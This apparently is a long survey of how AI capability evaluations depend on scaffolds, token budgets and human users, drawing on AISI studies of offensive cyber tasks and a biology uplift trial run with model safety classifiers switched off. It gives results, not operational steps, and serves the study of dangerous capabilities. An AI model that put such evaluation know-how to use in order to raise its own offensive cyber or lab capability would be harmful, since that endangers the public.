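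This was not a controlled comparison, because the best leaderboard entries typically used more compute on each task and often had separate prompts for finding the bug, writing tests and trying again. The 29 points therefore measure the difference between a quick general attempt and the best result from a competitive field on a popular benchmark. On Cybench, a set of security tasks, Pimpale and colleagues found a much smaller difference between low and high elicitation, which they think is probably because far fewer people had tried to raise scores there. A small elicitation gap may mean only that nobody has worked hard on the task.

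### Whether rankings survive a change of scaffold

If a new scaffold raised every model's score by the same amount, evaluators could still trust the order of the models. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) is sometimes cited for roughly this conclusion. Across eight benchmarks and 33 scaffolds, Ndzomga found that predictions of absolute scores got worse with an unfamiliar scaffold, while predictions of rank remained reliable.

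Ndzomga, though, wanted to know whether a shortened benchmark would rank agents in the same order as the full one. An agent here is a model together with its scaffold, so the same model in two scaffolds counts as two agents. He chose a subset of tasks using the results from all scaffolds but one, then tested it on agents that used the remaining scaffold. The short and full rankings matched closely, with a rank correlation of 0.92 for the best method of choosing tasks, and about 90% of pairs of agents were in the same order in both. Scores on the short test explained only 65% of the variation in full scores. Keeping only tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents had solved cut the number of tasks by 44% to 70%, which saves money. But each agent used the same scaffold in both tests, so these results don't show whether model A would still beat model B after both moved to a new scaffold.

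On GAIA, some models changed rank between scaffolds. At level 2, GPT-5.5 was ahead of Gemini with ReAct and behind it with the planner–executor, though by only 4 points. With the spoiled runs excluded, Opus ranked third of the three flagship models with ReAct and first with the planner–actor–rater.

*Model or Scaffold?* (2026) estimated how much the model and the scaffold each matter for coding agents. The best evidence comes from runs in which each model appears with two or more scaffolds and each scaffold with two or more models, since these allow the two effects to be separated. In those runs, 81% of the variation in ability came from the model, 14% from the scaffold and 5% from the particular pairing. Across all 166 runs, the scaffold's share was 38%, but in most of them neither the model nor the scaffold appeared in any other run, so the data could hardly separate their effects. A very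 good model will therefore usually beat a poor one in any reasonable scaffold. Between models of similar ability, the pairing can matter more. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got its best result, 53%, in one company's scaffold, but GPT-4o scored 26% in that scaffold, compared with 38% or 39% in two others.

Many comparisons of this kind also run each combination only once. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), GPT-4o's score on τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, moved by 26.7 points when only the scaffold changed, a difference of four tasks out of 15. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) reran every model to separate scaffold effects from luck. Across seven models, no scaffold was consistently the best, but some made a real difference with particular models. The paper also cites a scaffold that scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete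 one, so a low score may only reflect a poor connection.

### When the scaffold changes the question

A scaffold can also lower a score by altering the test. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six models on four benchmarks of bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them) and needless refusal. These mostly measure propensities rather than capabilities, but the problem he found applies to both. Each model answered 2,617 questions in four ways, producing 62,808 records. He excluded some of these, including 2,000 answers from the wrong version of Gemini, and analysed the remaining 60,112.

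The baseline was a direct call to the model. The first scaffold was a version of ReAct with a calculator, a scratchpad and a text search. In the second, a critic reviewed the first answer and the model could revise it once. The third, called map-reduce, split the question into parts, sent each part to a separate model call (a worker), and used a final call to combine the results.

Models gave a safe or correct answer 75.9% of the time with direct calls, 75.1% with ReAct, 75.0% with the critic and 68.6% with map-reduce. Gringras decided in advance to treat differences within two points as negligible, and both ReAct and the critic met that standard.

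Most of the questions were multiple choice. The drop with map-reduce occurred because the model almost never passed the answer options on to the workers when it split up a question. The workers answered an open question, and the final call then had to match their work to an option none of them had seen.

To test this explanation, Gringras put the options back into the workers' prompts for 200 questions on bias and truthfulness. Opus 4.6 had given 189 good answers with direct calls and 157 with map-reduce. With the options restored it gave 186, recovering 29 of the 32 lost answers (91%). DeepSeek V3.2 recovered 66% of its loss, Mistral Large 2 63% and GPT-5.2 40%. Llama 4 recovered none, so losing the options can't be the whole explanation. The restored prompts also told the workers to consider the options, and this instruction may have helped by itself.

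In a separate experiment, he asked five models the same 220 questions with and without answer options.

| Benchmark | Multiple choice | Open question |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy (share of answers that resist it) | 33.7% | 53.3% |
| BBQ (social bias) | 94.3% | 99.2% |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% |
| Facts about AI | 77.0% | 76.0% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 85.4% | 76.2% |

On the three safety benchmarks in this table, scores on multiple-choice and open questions differed by 5 to 20 points. Some of this difference may come from marking, since a program read the multiple-choice answers and another language model judged the open ones. Half of the answers came from a scaffold that gave the full question to three workers and combined their answers. In multiple choice, this scaffold got 772 of 1,100 answers right, the same number as a direct call. On open questions, it got 837 right, compared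 with 843 for a direct call.

Open questions raised the scores for bias and truthfulness while map-reduce lowered them, so the format experiment doesn't by itself explain the fall. The scores seem to have fallen because the model answered one kind of question and was marked on another. An evaluator who saw only the total scores might have concluded that dividing up work makes models less truthful. Before blaming a scaffold, she should check that the model still received the whole question and that the marking stayed the same.

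The prompts inside a scaffold can matter more than its structure. Gringras's critic had instructions to look for bias, among other faults. With this critic, accuracy fell from 84.9% to 67.9% on BBQ questions where the text contained the answer. When he strengthened the instruction to look for bias and kept the number of calls the same, BBQ accuracy fell for all six models, by between 2 and 22 points. A critic with a different prompt might not reduce accuracy.

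The near-zero averages for ReAct and the critic also hide large differences between models and benchmarks. They don't contradict the large gaps on GAIA, where a model without a working search tool can't find many of the answers. A model can answer a multiple-choice question about bias without any tools, and in about three quarters of the ReAct runs the model called none.

### When the scaffold supplies the ability

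In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had strong models write scaffolds for a weaker one, GPT-5.4-mini. The tasks came from four benchmarks that require keeping track of what other people believe. Each strong model was given 195 questions with answers and could revise its scaffold any number of times. The best scaffold raised the weaker model's average accuracy from 49% to 91%, with no change to its weights.

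Most of the gain came from moving the reasoning out of the model and into ordinary code. The scaffolds identified the type of question, worked out the beliefs with fixed rules where they could, and forced the answer into the required format. On one benchmark, the builders found that such rules could fully exploit the structure of the questions.

It would be odd to say that GPT-5.4-mini could always track beliefs well enough to score 91%. Greenblatt and colleagues ruled out prompts that supply the ability under test, such as a dictionary in a translation test, and a program that solves the puzzle gives similar help. An evaluator could check how much the program contributes by running the same scaffold with a much weaker model. If the score barely falls, the ability is mostly in the code. The source of the ability matters a good deal for the claim that the model itself had a hidden ability,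 and for predicting how it will do on puzzles that the code doesn't cover, though it may not matter to someone deciding whether to worry about a finished product.

### The AI Security Institute's protocol

Evaluators thus have many ways to raise a score and to misread the result. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* summarises a checklist that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has written for its own teams. Under the checklist, researchers should set a baseline, choose the type of analysis and run a pilot study. They should look for gross failures, such as a tool that the model isn't using properly, and try prompting techniques that might help. They should also report attempts that didn't work, so that colleagues don't repeat them. NAAIMES (2026), an international network, has published similar guidance for outside evaluators.

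The checklist also warns against leaking test data into the scaffold. Anyone who tunes a scaffold on the tasks used to report its results will overstate how well it does on other tasks. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* reports that other researchers found such a leak in a published benchmark, τ-bench, where one of the official scaffolds gives the model worked examples that overlap with the test questions.

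AISI uses elicitation both to find a model's upper limit and to represent different malicious users. These users differ in their skill at elicitation, in whether they know the subject well enough to write good prompts and judge the answers, and in how much computing they can pay for. Plain questions with no tools might represent a novice, for example, and a scaffold with specialist prompts and many parallel attempts might represent a well-funded team. The evaluator then reports a result for each user instead of a single maximum. This is a sensible way to choose among the many possible scaffolds, but it relies on guesses about what such people would do, and a researcher who writes simple prompts still knows better than a novice which answers to trust.

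### Five to twenty times the training compute

AISI also reports that elicitation can improve performance as much as increasing training compute "between five and twenty times". The figure almost certainly comes from a survey published in December 2023 by Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They wanted to compare techniques that people had tested on different benchmarks, so they converted each improvement into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain:

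gain = C′ / C.

C is the computing used to train the model, and C′ is the computing needed to train a model that does equally well without the technique. For example, Toolformer, a fairly small model that had learned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat GPT-3 on tests of facts and arithmetic. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computing to train, so the gain from tools on those tests was more than 20.

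Davidson and colleagues found that most techniques gave a gain of more than 5 and some gave more than 20. AISI presents these two minimums as the ends of a range, but the individual estimates vary far more widely. For example, training a model to follow instructions gave a gain of over 3,900 on following instructions and none on many other language tests.

The survey also provides little evidence about scaffolds, which it covered alongside tools, prompts, further training and ways of choosing among several answers. Only one of its three scaffolding examples had enough data for an estimate. That estimate was a gain of more than 10 on a programming test, and the scaffold cost about 80 times as much to run as a single answer. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and say they don't have high confidence in any single estimate.

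The techniques date from 2023 or earlier, and developers have since built several of them, including step-by-step reasoning and tool use, into the models they release. Outside evaluators could therefore gain less from adding scaffolds now, or more if newer models use them better. The old figure is good evidence that a model's abilities can grow substantially after its release, but a poor guide to how much a particular 2026 score understates what a model can do.

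## Changing how much computing the model may use: the AISI curves

Davidson and colleagues measured improvements in terms of the computing used to train a model. A trained model also uses computing each time it works on a task, and whoever runs it decides how much to allow. Researchers call this test-time compute or inference compute and usually count it in tokens. In several studies published in 2026, AISI raised the token budget far above the usual level and drew capability curves, which plot success against tokens used.

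### One long attempt or many short ones

A model can use extra tokens for one long attempt, which gives it time to test its work and change course, or for many separate attempts. Researchers call the first serial use of computing and the second parallel use. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, the probability that 50 attempts all fail is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, so at least one will succeed about 92% of the time.

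This helps only someone who can recognise a correct answer. A burglar with 50 keys knows which one works because the door opens, but a patient with 50 suggested diagnoses, two or three of them right, has no such test. If he picks one at random, he will still be right only 5% of the time. He could take the most common diagnosis, but that fails if the model keeps making the same mistake.

It also helps only if the attempts are independent. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a March 2026 study with the security company Irregular, describes a hypothetical model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. Those 50 million tokens are also enough for 25 short attempts. If each attempt has a 5% chance on every task, at least one of the 25 will succeed 72% of the time, compared with 30% for one long attempt. But if the model solves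 the same few tasks every time, as Flat might, 25 short attempts will still solve only 5% of tasks.

### What McFadyen and colleagues varied

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) combines results for 12 models on seven benchmarks. The main experiment tested three Claude Opus models and three GPT models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five of the benchmarks. AISI had already run the other two, both cybersecurity tests, on an overlapping set of models.

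In the main experiment, every model worked in the same ReAct-style scaffold, with three changes from usual practice:

- The token budget was between 5 million and 30 million per attempt.
- When the record of an attempt passed 130,000 tokens, the scaffold replaced the older part with a summary written by the model, so that the attempt could continue beyond the amount of text the model can read at once.
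- The model could submit up to 999 answers. The attempt ended early if a second language model judged that at least three answers in a row were equivalent.

Each model attempted each task ten times. In five attempts, it was told after every submission whether the answer was correct (or, on the medical benchmark, how many points it had earned). In the other five, it was told only that its answer had been saved.

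To draw the curve, the researchers recorded how many tokens each attempt had used when it first reached its best answer. If three of five attempts succeed, after 0.4 million, 3 million and 9 million tokens, the success rate is 20% at 1 million tokens, 40% at 5 million and 60% at 10 million. A single set of long runs therefore gives the whole curve, although a model told it had only 1 million tokens might have worked differently.

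### Where the curves flattened

The table shows the average gain from raising the budget from the top of its usual range to AISI's limit. In the last column, a model's curve counts as still rising if its slope over the final doubling of tokens was at least one percentage point per tenfold increase.

| Benchmark | Usual budget | AISI's limit | Gain in points | Models still rising at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
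| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | All six |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | Some, with no clear pattern |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | Mostly the newer ones |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | One without feedback, two with it |
| HealthBench Hard (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | None |

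McFadyen and colleagues conclude that larger budgets add little on the two software benchmarks. This seems right for SWE-Bench Pro but not for TerminalBench, where the budget rose by only 37%. Dividing each gain by the number of tenfold increases in the budget gives about 9 points for TerminalBench, compared with 12 for FrontierMath, 6 for Humanity's Last Exam and 1 for SWE-Bench Pro. The gain also depends on the starting budget. TerminalBench sets a different time limit for each task, and McFadyen and colleagues estimate that these limits correspond to between 0.9 million and 7.3 million tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a July 2026 account of this research, starts from 1 million tokens and reports that a tenfold increase raised performance on the software benchmarks by about 25%.

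The FrontierMath result is less certain than it looks, because the test had only twelve problems and newer models may have seen some of them in training.

On HealthBench, all six models levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. AISI attributes this to the models having no tools on that test, because it thinks extra computing helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. But the models also had no tools on Humanity's Last Exam, where they kept improving well past the usual budget. McFadyen and colleagues say the HealthBench result could also reflect missing knowledge, an unsuitable scaffold or the limits of the marking program.

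Some of the other curves may have flattened because of the rule about repeated answers. Without feedback, at least 92% of attempts on every benchmark except TerminalBench ended because the model kept submitting the same answer, and few ran out of tokens. A scaffold that pushed the model towards a new approach might have produced further gains.

The cybersecurity curves showed more room for improvement. On 71 capture-the-flag puzzles, in which the model must break into a system to find hidden text, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. In the March study, models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The other cybersecurity test, The Last Ones, is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Three of the five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. The other two had levelled off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 because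 it could get no further and Claude Mythos Preview with most of the steps complete.

More tokens can also make results worse. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), agents estimated the redshift of galaxies, which measures how far the universe's expansion has stretched their light. The score was R², which is negative when predictions are worse than always guessing the average. With no extra information about the task, a larger budget lowered the average score from −0.43 to −0.71, probably because the agents went further with a wrong approach. The larger budget raised the score from −0.61 to −0.38 when the agents knew more about the required interface. When they had the full protocol, every run matched the reference score whatever the budget. An evaluator who varied the budget at only one level of information would have misjudged its effect.

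*What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) found something similar when agents trained other models. Extra tokens improved results on easier benchmarks. On a set of competition mathematics problems, one more problem was solved with about 14 million more tokens, which could have been luck. The agents spent the tokens refining their initial strategy, but they needed a different one.

### Does feedback measure search instead of ability?

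A model that can keep submitting answers until it is told one is right may succeed more by trying many answers than by solving the problem. McFadyen and colleagues reduced this problem by removing the multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, since a model could have tried every option. The attempts without feedback are a further check. The table shows how many percentage points models gained between their first submission and their best result.

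| Benchmark | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 5.3 | 7.5 |
| TerminalBench | 8.4 | 12.4 |
| HealthBench | 12.7 | 15.7 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 12.7 | 16.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9.3 | 25.2 |

On four of the benchmarks, the gain without feedback was between two thirds and four fifths of the gain with it. On Humanity's Last Exam it was little more than a third, so the objection is strongest there. Raising the token budget from the usual level to AISI's limit showed the same pattern. On Humanity's Last Exam, it added 15.5 points with feedback and 8.3 without. On FrontierMath, it added 11.9 points with feedback and 11.4 without.

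Even without feedback, an attempt counted as successful if any submission was correct, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one. This was a kind of outside help, because a real user wouldn't know which submission to keep. McFadyen and colleagues therefore also marked only the first or only the last submission. This lowered success rates on most benchmarks, most of all on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. It made no difference on SWE-Bench Pro, where models that found a correct repair kept it. The results for longer runs and for parallel attempts held under all three ways of marking.

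So feedback doesn't explain most of the improvement, except on Humanity's Last Exam. Whether a test should include feedback depends on who will use the model. A programmer can run software tests and an intruder can see whether she got in, so a score with feedback is a fair estimate of what the model would do for them. The score without feedback is more useful to someone with an open question about history. AISI ran its cybersecurity tests only with feedback, which suits the subject but means there are no scores without feedback for comparison.

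### Splitting the same budget

McFadyen and colleagues also used their data to compare one long attempt with ten attempts that each had a tenth of the tokens. At the largest budgets, at least one of the ten succeeded slightly more often than the single long attempt on FrontierMath (65% against 63%) and SWE-Bench Pro (70% against 67%), and the gap was larger on TerminalBench (72% against 66%). On all three, splitting the budget helped only when the total was near the limit, because the short attempts needed enough tokens to make progress. Newer models gained less from splitting. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse on FrontierMath with ten short attempts than with one long one.

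The gains were larger on Humanity's Last Exam, from 42% to 61%, and on HealthBench, from 50% to 78%. The HealthBench figure is probably too high. For this comparison, the researchers counted any answer that scored above 0.38 out of 1 as a success. Compared with two stronger judges, the marking program overrated 17% of a sample of answers by more than 0.20 and underrated a similar share by as much. McFadyen and colleagues argue that these errors cancel out. That would be true of an average, but here one high mark among ten answers is enough for a success. If the errors were independent, ten answers that each deserved 0.20 would have an 84% chance of including at least one false success. The errors clustered on particular questions, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

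*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) compared long runs with repeated attempts on tasks where solutions vary in quality, using budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. It rated solutions on the Elo scale from chess, where a lead of 400 points means winning ten times for every loss. The best of 100 independent attempts will beat the best of another 10 with odds of ten to one, so independent attempts gain exactly 400 points for every tenfold increase in tokens. All four agent systems kept improving, but at the largest budgets they gained less than 400 points per tenfold increase, so new attempts would have been a better use of the tokens than continuing.

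### The time horizon moves with the budget

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the research organisation METR, defined a model's time horizon as the time humans typically take to complete the tasks that the model completes with 50% success. An evaluator gives each task a human completion time, plots the model's success rate against it, fits a falling S-shaped curve, and reads off the time at which the curve crosses 50%. AISI usually uses 80%, which gives a shorter horizon.

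AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 2.5 million tokens per task and AISI's testing setup, would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take human experts 16 minutes, provided the tasks are similar to AISI's own. Experts completed just over a third of AISI's tasks while being timed. For the rest, AISI used experts' estimates of how long the tasks would take.

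According to the July account, one recent model's 80% horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours when AISI raised the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens. With the same increase, the latest point on the trend line through the past year's best models rose from about 2 hours to 14 hours.

The larger budget also made progress look faster, with a trend about 60% steeper. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the horizon doubled every 40 to 50 days at 50 million tokens, compared with every 67 to 91 days at 2.5 million. The trend is steeper because newer models gain more from extra tokens. Suppose the larger budget raises an older model's horizon from 20 to 40 minutes and a newer model's from 40 minutes to 4 hours. The newer model's horizon is then twice as long as the older one's with the small budget and six times as long with the large one.

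The 14-hour figure is less certain than the direction of the change. In May, the longest task in AISI's set was expected to take an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks took eight hours or more. If AISI was still using those tasks in July, 14 hours is longer than any task it tested. AISI also said in May that, without the cap of 2.5 million tokens, models succeeded too often for anyone to calculate a horizon. Its July estimates use a penalised fit, a statistical method that can give a finite horizon even when a model succeeds at nearly every task, but the result depends partly on the penalty chosen.

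AISI knows that the cap understates what models can do, and kept it in its May results so that it could compare models over time. That is reasonable for tracking a trend, but readers could easily mistake the result for the longest task a model can handle.

*Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary of research by the company Lyptus Research, reports a similar effect. GPT-5.3 Codex's 50% horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours after researchers reran its failed tasks with 10 million tokens. Some of that increase may have come from having a second attempt, because the researchers reran only the failures and so the result could only improve.

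### Why a cap cuts off the longest tasks first

Longer tasks need more tokens. AISI took 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of its own cyber tasks, and found the fewest tokens that any model had used to solve each one. The results roughly fit a power law,

tokens = c × (human time)^a,

with a between about 0.7 and 1.0. Suppose a is 1 and a model needs 1 million tokens for each hour of expert work. A half-hour task then takes 0.5 million tokens, a three-hour task 3 million and a twenty-hour task 20 million. With a cap of 2.5 million, the model can finish only the half-hour task, even if it has the skill for all three. The Last Ones, which AISI estimates would take an expert about 20 hours, fits this picture, since no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

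AISI also says that a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens and a one-hour task takes millions. That is at least a hundredfold increase for a task sixty times as long, a steeper rise than AISI's own exponents imply. The exponents and these token counts support the same conclusion about caps, but neither is precise enough to calculate the budget for a new task.

Models also fail at long tasks for reasons other than running out of tokens. If running out of tokens were the only reason, and a were 1, twenty times the budget would make the horizon twenty times as long. In AISI's results, the horizon became six or seven times as long.

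An evaluator can separate attempts that ended with a wrong answer from attempts that stopped before reaching an answer. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) proposes estimating the probabilities of a correct answer, an incorrect answer and no answer yet at any budget. Two models may both succeed 40% of the time, but if one gives wrong answers in the other 60% and the other runs out of tokens, the second is more likely to improve with a larger budget.

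A larger token budget may not help, even when a model runs out of tokens. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), an international joint testing exercise, one model reached its token limit on about 81% of the Cybench security tasks it failed, but a much larger budget hardly raised its success rate. Reaching the limit is a good reason to run a longer test, but it doesn't show that the model would have succeeded with more tokens.

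### Newer models that do worse

McFadyen and colleagues looked at how newer models had improved on tasks from five of the main benchmarks and on the capture-the-flag puzzles. Newer models solved more tasks on all six benchmarks. On five of the six, they also solved the tasks within their reach more consistently, and on four they used fewer tokens to do it.

These averages hide some losses. In its July account, AISI reports that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the task set. If a new model does better on 50 tasks out of 100, worse on 20 and the same on 30, its average score will probably be higher, but a company that relies on one of the 20 has a reason not to upgrade.

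Some of the losses may be due to chance. If two equally good models each make five attempts at a task they solve half the time, the newer one will do worse than the older one 38% of the time. Chance produces no difference on tasks that both models always solve or always fail, so the share of losses due to chance depends on how many tasks fall between these extremes. AISI left the details of this analysis for a later paper, which had not appeared on its blog by the end of October 2026.

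### Reporting performance against compute

In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a talk at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Noam Brown proposed that evaluators report curves of performance against compute instead of single scores. He also wants benchmarks and companies' safety frameworks to account for realistic use with large budgets. McFadyen and colleagues recommend much the same, and add that evaluators should state how many submissions they allowed and what feedback the model received.

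Current practice is far from this. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 benchmark papers, company reports and leaderboards, and found that 42 gave no token budget. A few developers have begun to publish curves. OpenAI, for example, has reported how its model's probability of solving a geometry problem posed by Paul Erdős changed with test-time compute.

An evaluator needs at least part of the curve to find out whether performance has levelled off. One score would be enough if performance always levelled off at the same affordable budget. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* found that performance levelled off after some number of tokens in every period of model releases it examined, but the largest useful budget grew over time. A limit that was high enough for last year's models may therefore be too low for this year's. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative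 budgets", the point at which extra tokens stop enabling a model to complete new tasks.

The curves are affordable to produce at moderate budgets. In the March study, an attempt with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and at most $60. At the average cost, five attempts at each of 71 tasks cost about $3,600 per model. Larger budgets become expensive because success rose by roughly the same amount each time the budget doubled. In AISI's hypothetical example, success rises from 5% to 30% as the budget grows 25-fold, so gaining another 25 points would take another 25-fold increase, to 1.25 billion tokens per attempt. If costs rose in proportion, the same set of tests would cost about $89,000. Budgets on this scale are already in use. In an Epoch AI test that AISI cites, a model used up to 1 billion tokens to rebuild existing software from scratch.

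Irregular suggests calculating the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This cost starts high when the budget is too small for anything to work, falls as successes appear, and rises again when extra tokens mostly prolong attempts that have already gone wrong. The budget that minimizes it is sensible for a business but can be too low for a safety test, because a well-funded attacker may be willing to pay much more than the minimum for one success.

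### Predicting expensive results from cheap runs

Evaluators would save a lot of money if they could predict what a model would do with a large computing budget by running it on a small one. AISI lists whether this is possible as an open question, and the evidence so far is discouraging. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) gave forecasters the first 5 to 20% of a research agent's run and asked them to predict how its best score would change. No forecaster, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, did better than assuming the score would stay the same. Scores rose in sudden steps separated by long flat stretches, and the models predicted gains that never happened.

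When the forecasters saw several runs of each task together, they could partly rank the tasks by how much room was left for improvement, and they did this better with eight runs than with two. An evaluator could use such a ranking to decide which tasks deserve a larger budget, though not to predict what the larger budget will achieve.

Other methods reduce the computing a test needs but do not predict results at larger budgets. *EarlyEval* (2026) trained a program on the records of earlier agents to stop a run once its outcome seemed clear. On SWE-bench Verified, it could stop about 35% of runs with 95% accuracy, which saved 26% of the steps and changed each agent's score by 1.1 points on average. However, a new model may be able to recover from situations in which older agents always failed, and the program would stop its run too early.

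AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces a tool for reducing the number of repeated runs instead of their length. It stops repeating a test once the estimated success rate is precise enough or has stopped changing, and it requires more data when the success rate is below 1%. In trials on public benchmarks, it cut the number of planned runs by between 57% and 97% with almost no effect on the scores. But even a very precise estimate of the success rate at 2.5 million tokens doesn't show what the rate would be at other token budgets.

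Tests that record partial progress may be a better basis for prediction. On The Last Ones, a count of complete attacks alone would have shown no successes below 30 million tokens, leaving no trend to extrapolate. The number of steps completed, out of 32, shows whether a model got stuck at the start or was still advancing when its tokens ran out.

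## Changing who uses the model: trials with human participants

Scaffolds and token budgets change what a model does when it works alone. Most people use a model through conversation, so the result also depends on them. They have to know what to ask, give the model the facts it needs, notice when it is wrong and sometimes carry out its advice by hand. AISI imitates users of different skill levels by using simpler or better prompts, but researchers can also recruit real people and see how well they do.

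In a randomised uplift trial, researchers randomly assign participants to work either with an AI system or with only other resources, usually the internet. The two groups should then have similar ability and motivation on average, so a large enough difference in results probably comes from the system. If 30% succeed with it and 20% without it, the uplift is 10 percentage points, or a ratio of 1.5. A benchmark doesn't measure uplift, because it doesn't show how much of the model's ability reaches the user or how well the user would have done without the model.

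### Medical advice for the public

Bean, Payne and colleagues, led from the University of Oxford, measured both in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, February 2026). They gave 1,298 people in the UK written scenarios, such as one about a student who suddenly gets a very severe headache at the cinema. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups could consult a chatbot running on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group could use anything they would normally use at home, and most relied on internet searches or their own knowledge.

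Given the scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in less than 44.2%. The control group did about as well as these people on the course of action, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. If a third of the people with chatbots named a relevant condition, this means about 47% of the control group did.

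The transcripts show that much of the models' ability was lost before the participants wrote down an answer.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when working alone | Named one in conversation with a participant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

One reason is that people left out relevant information. Of 30 sampled conversations, 16 began with only part of it. The models were also inconsistent. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care, while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

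The rest of the loss came when participants chose which suggestions to believe. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, so they did hardly better than if they had chosen from the suggestions at random.

The comparison is a little unfair to the participants, because the models working alone received a complete description written by doctors. A real patient has no such description and may not know which symptoms matter. Doctors deal with this by asking questions, and a chatbot that did the same might recover some of the lost performance.

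Tests without human participants would not have revealed the problem. Bean and colleagues asked the models 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions, and in several cases a model scored above 80% on a topic where fewer than 20% of its users succeeded. They also replaced the participants with language models playing patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and they did poorly on different scenarios than people did.

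### The Active Site laboratory trial

By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Biosecurity researchers worried that such a model could guide an untrained person through dangerous laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it could, using low-risk materials. The non-profit Active Site ran the trial in the summer of 2025.

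The 153 participants had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half were in biological fields. They all received four hours of training in how to use language models. Then 76 were randomly assigned to use only the internet, and 77 to use the internet plus the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. Both groups had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They knew what they had to produce but weren't told how. The scientists who assessed the results didn't know who had used a model.

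The trial mainly measured how many people completed all three core tasks, which together represent the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 people without them (6.6%).

| Task | Internet and models | Internet alone |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
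| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

None of these differences was statistically significant, though the one for growing cells came close (P = 0.059). That difference was significant among people who attended at least 35 sessions, where 80% of those with models succeeded, compared with 63% of those without. The group with models also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner.

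Hong and colleagues then divided the last four tasks into 22 steps. The group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. These results are not independent, because the same people attempted all the steps and anyone who fails an early step of a task also misses the later ones. A few able participants could therefore put one group ahead throughout. A statistical model that allows for the order of the steps gave a probability of between 81% and 96%, depending on the task, that access to models helped people get further.

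In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 forecasters before the results were known. Most expected a much larger effect than the results showed.

| Median forecast of success at all three core tasks | Internet alone | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts) | 8% | 16% |
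| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Everyone, including biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

### What nine successes can rule out

Only nine of the 153 people succeeded, so luck matters a great deal. Two more successes in the group with models would have put it ahead, at 7.8%. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two groups' success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with models cutting the success rate by about three quarters or multiplying it by about two and a half.

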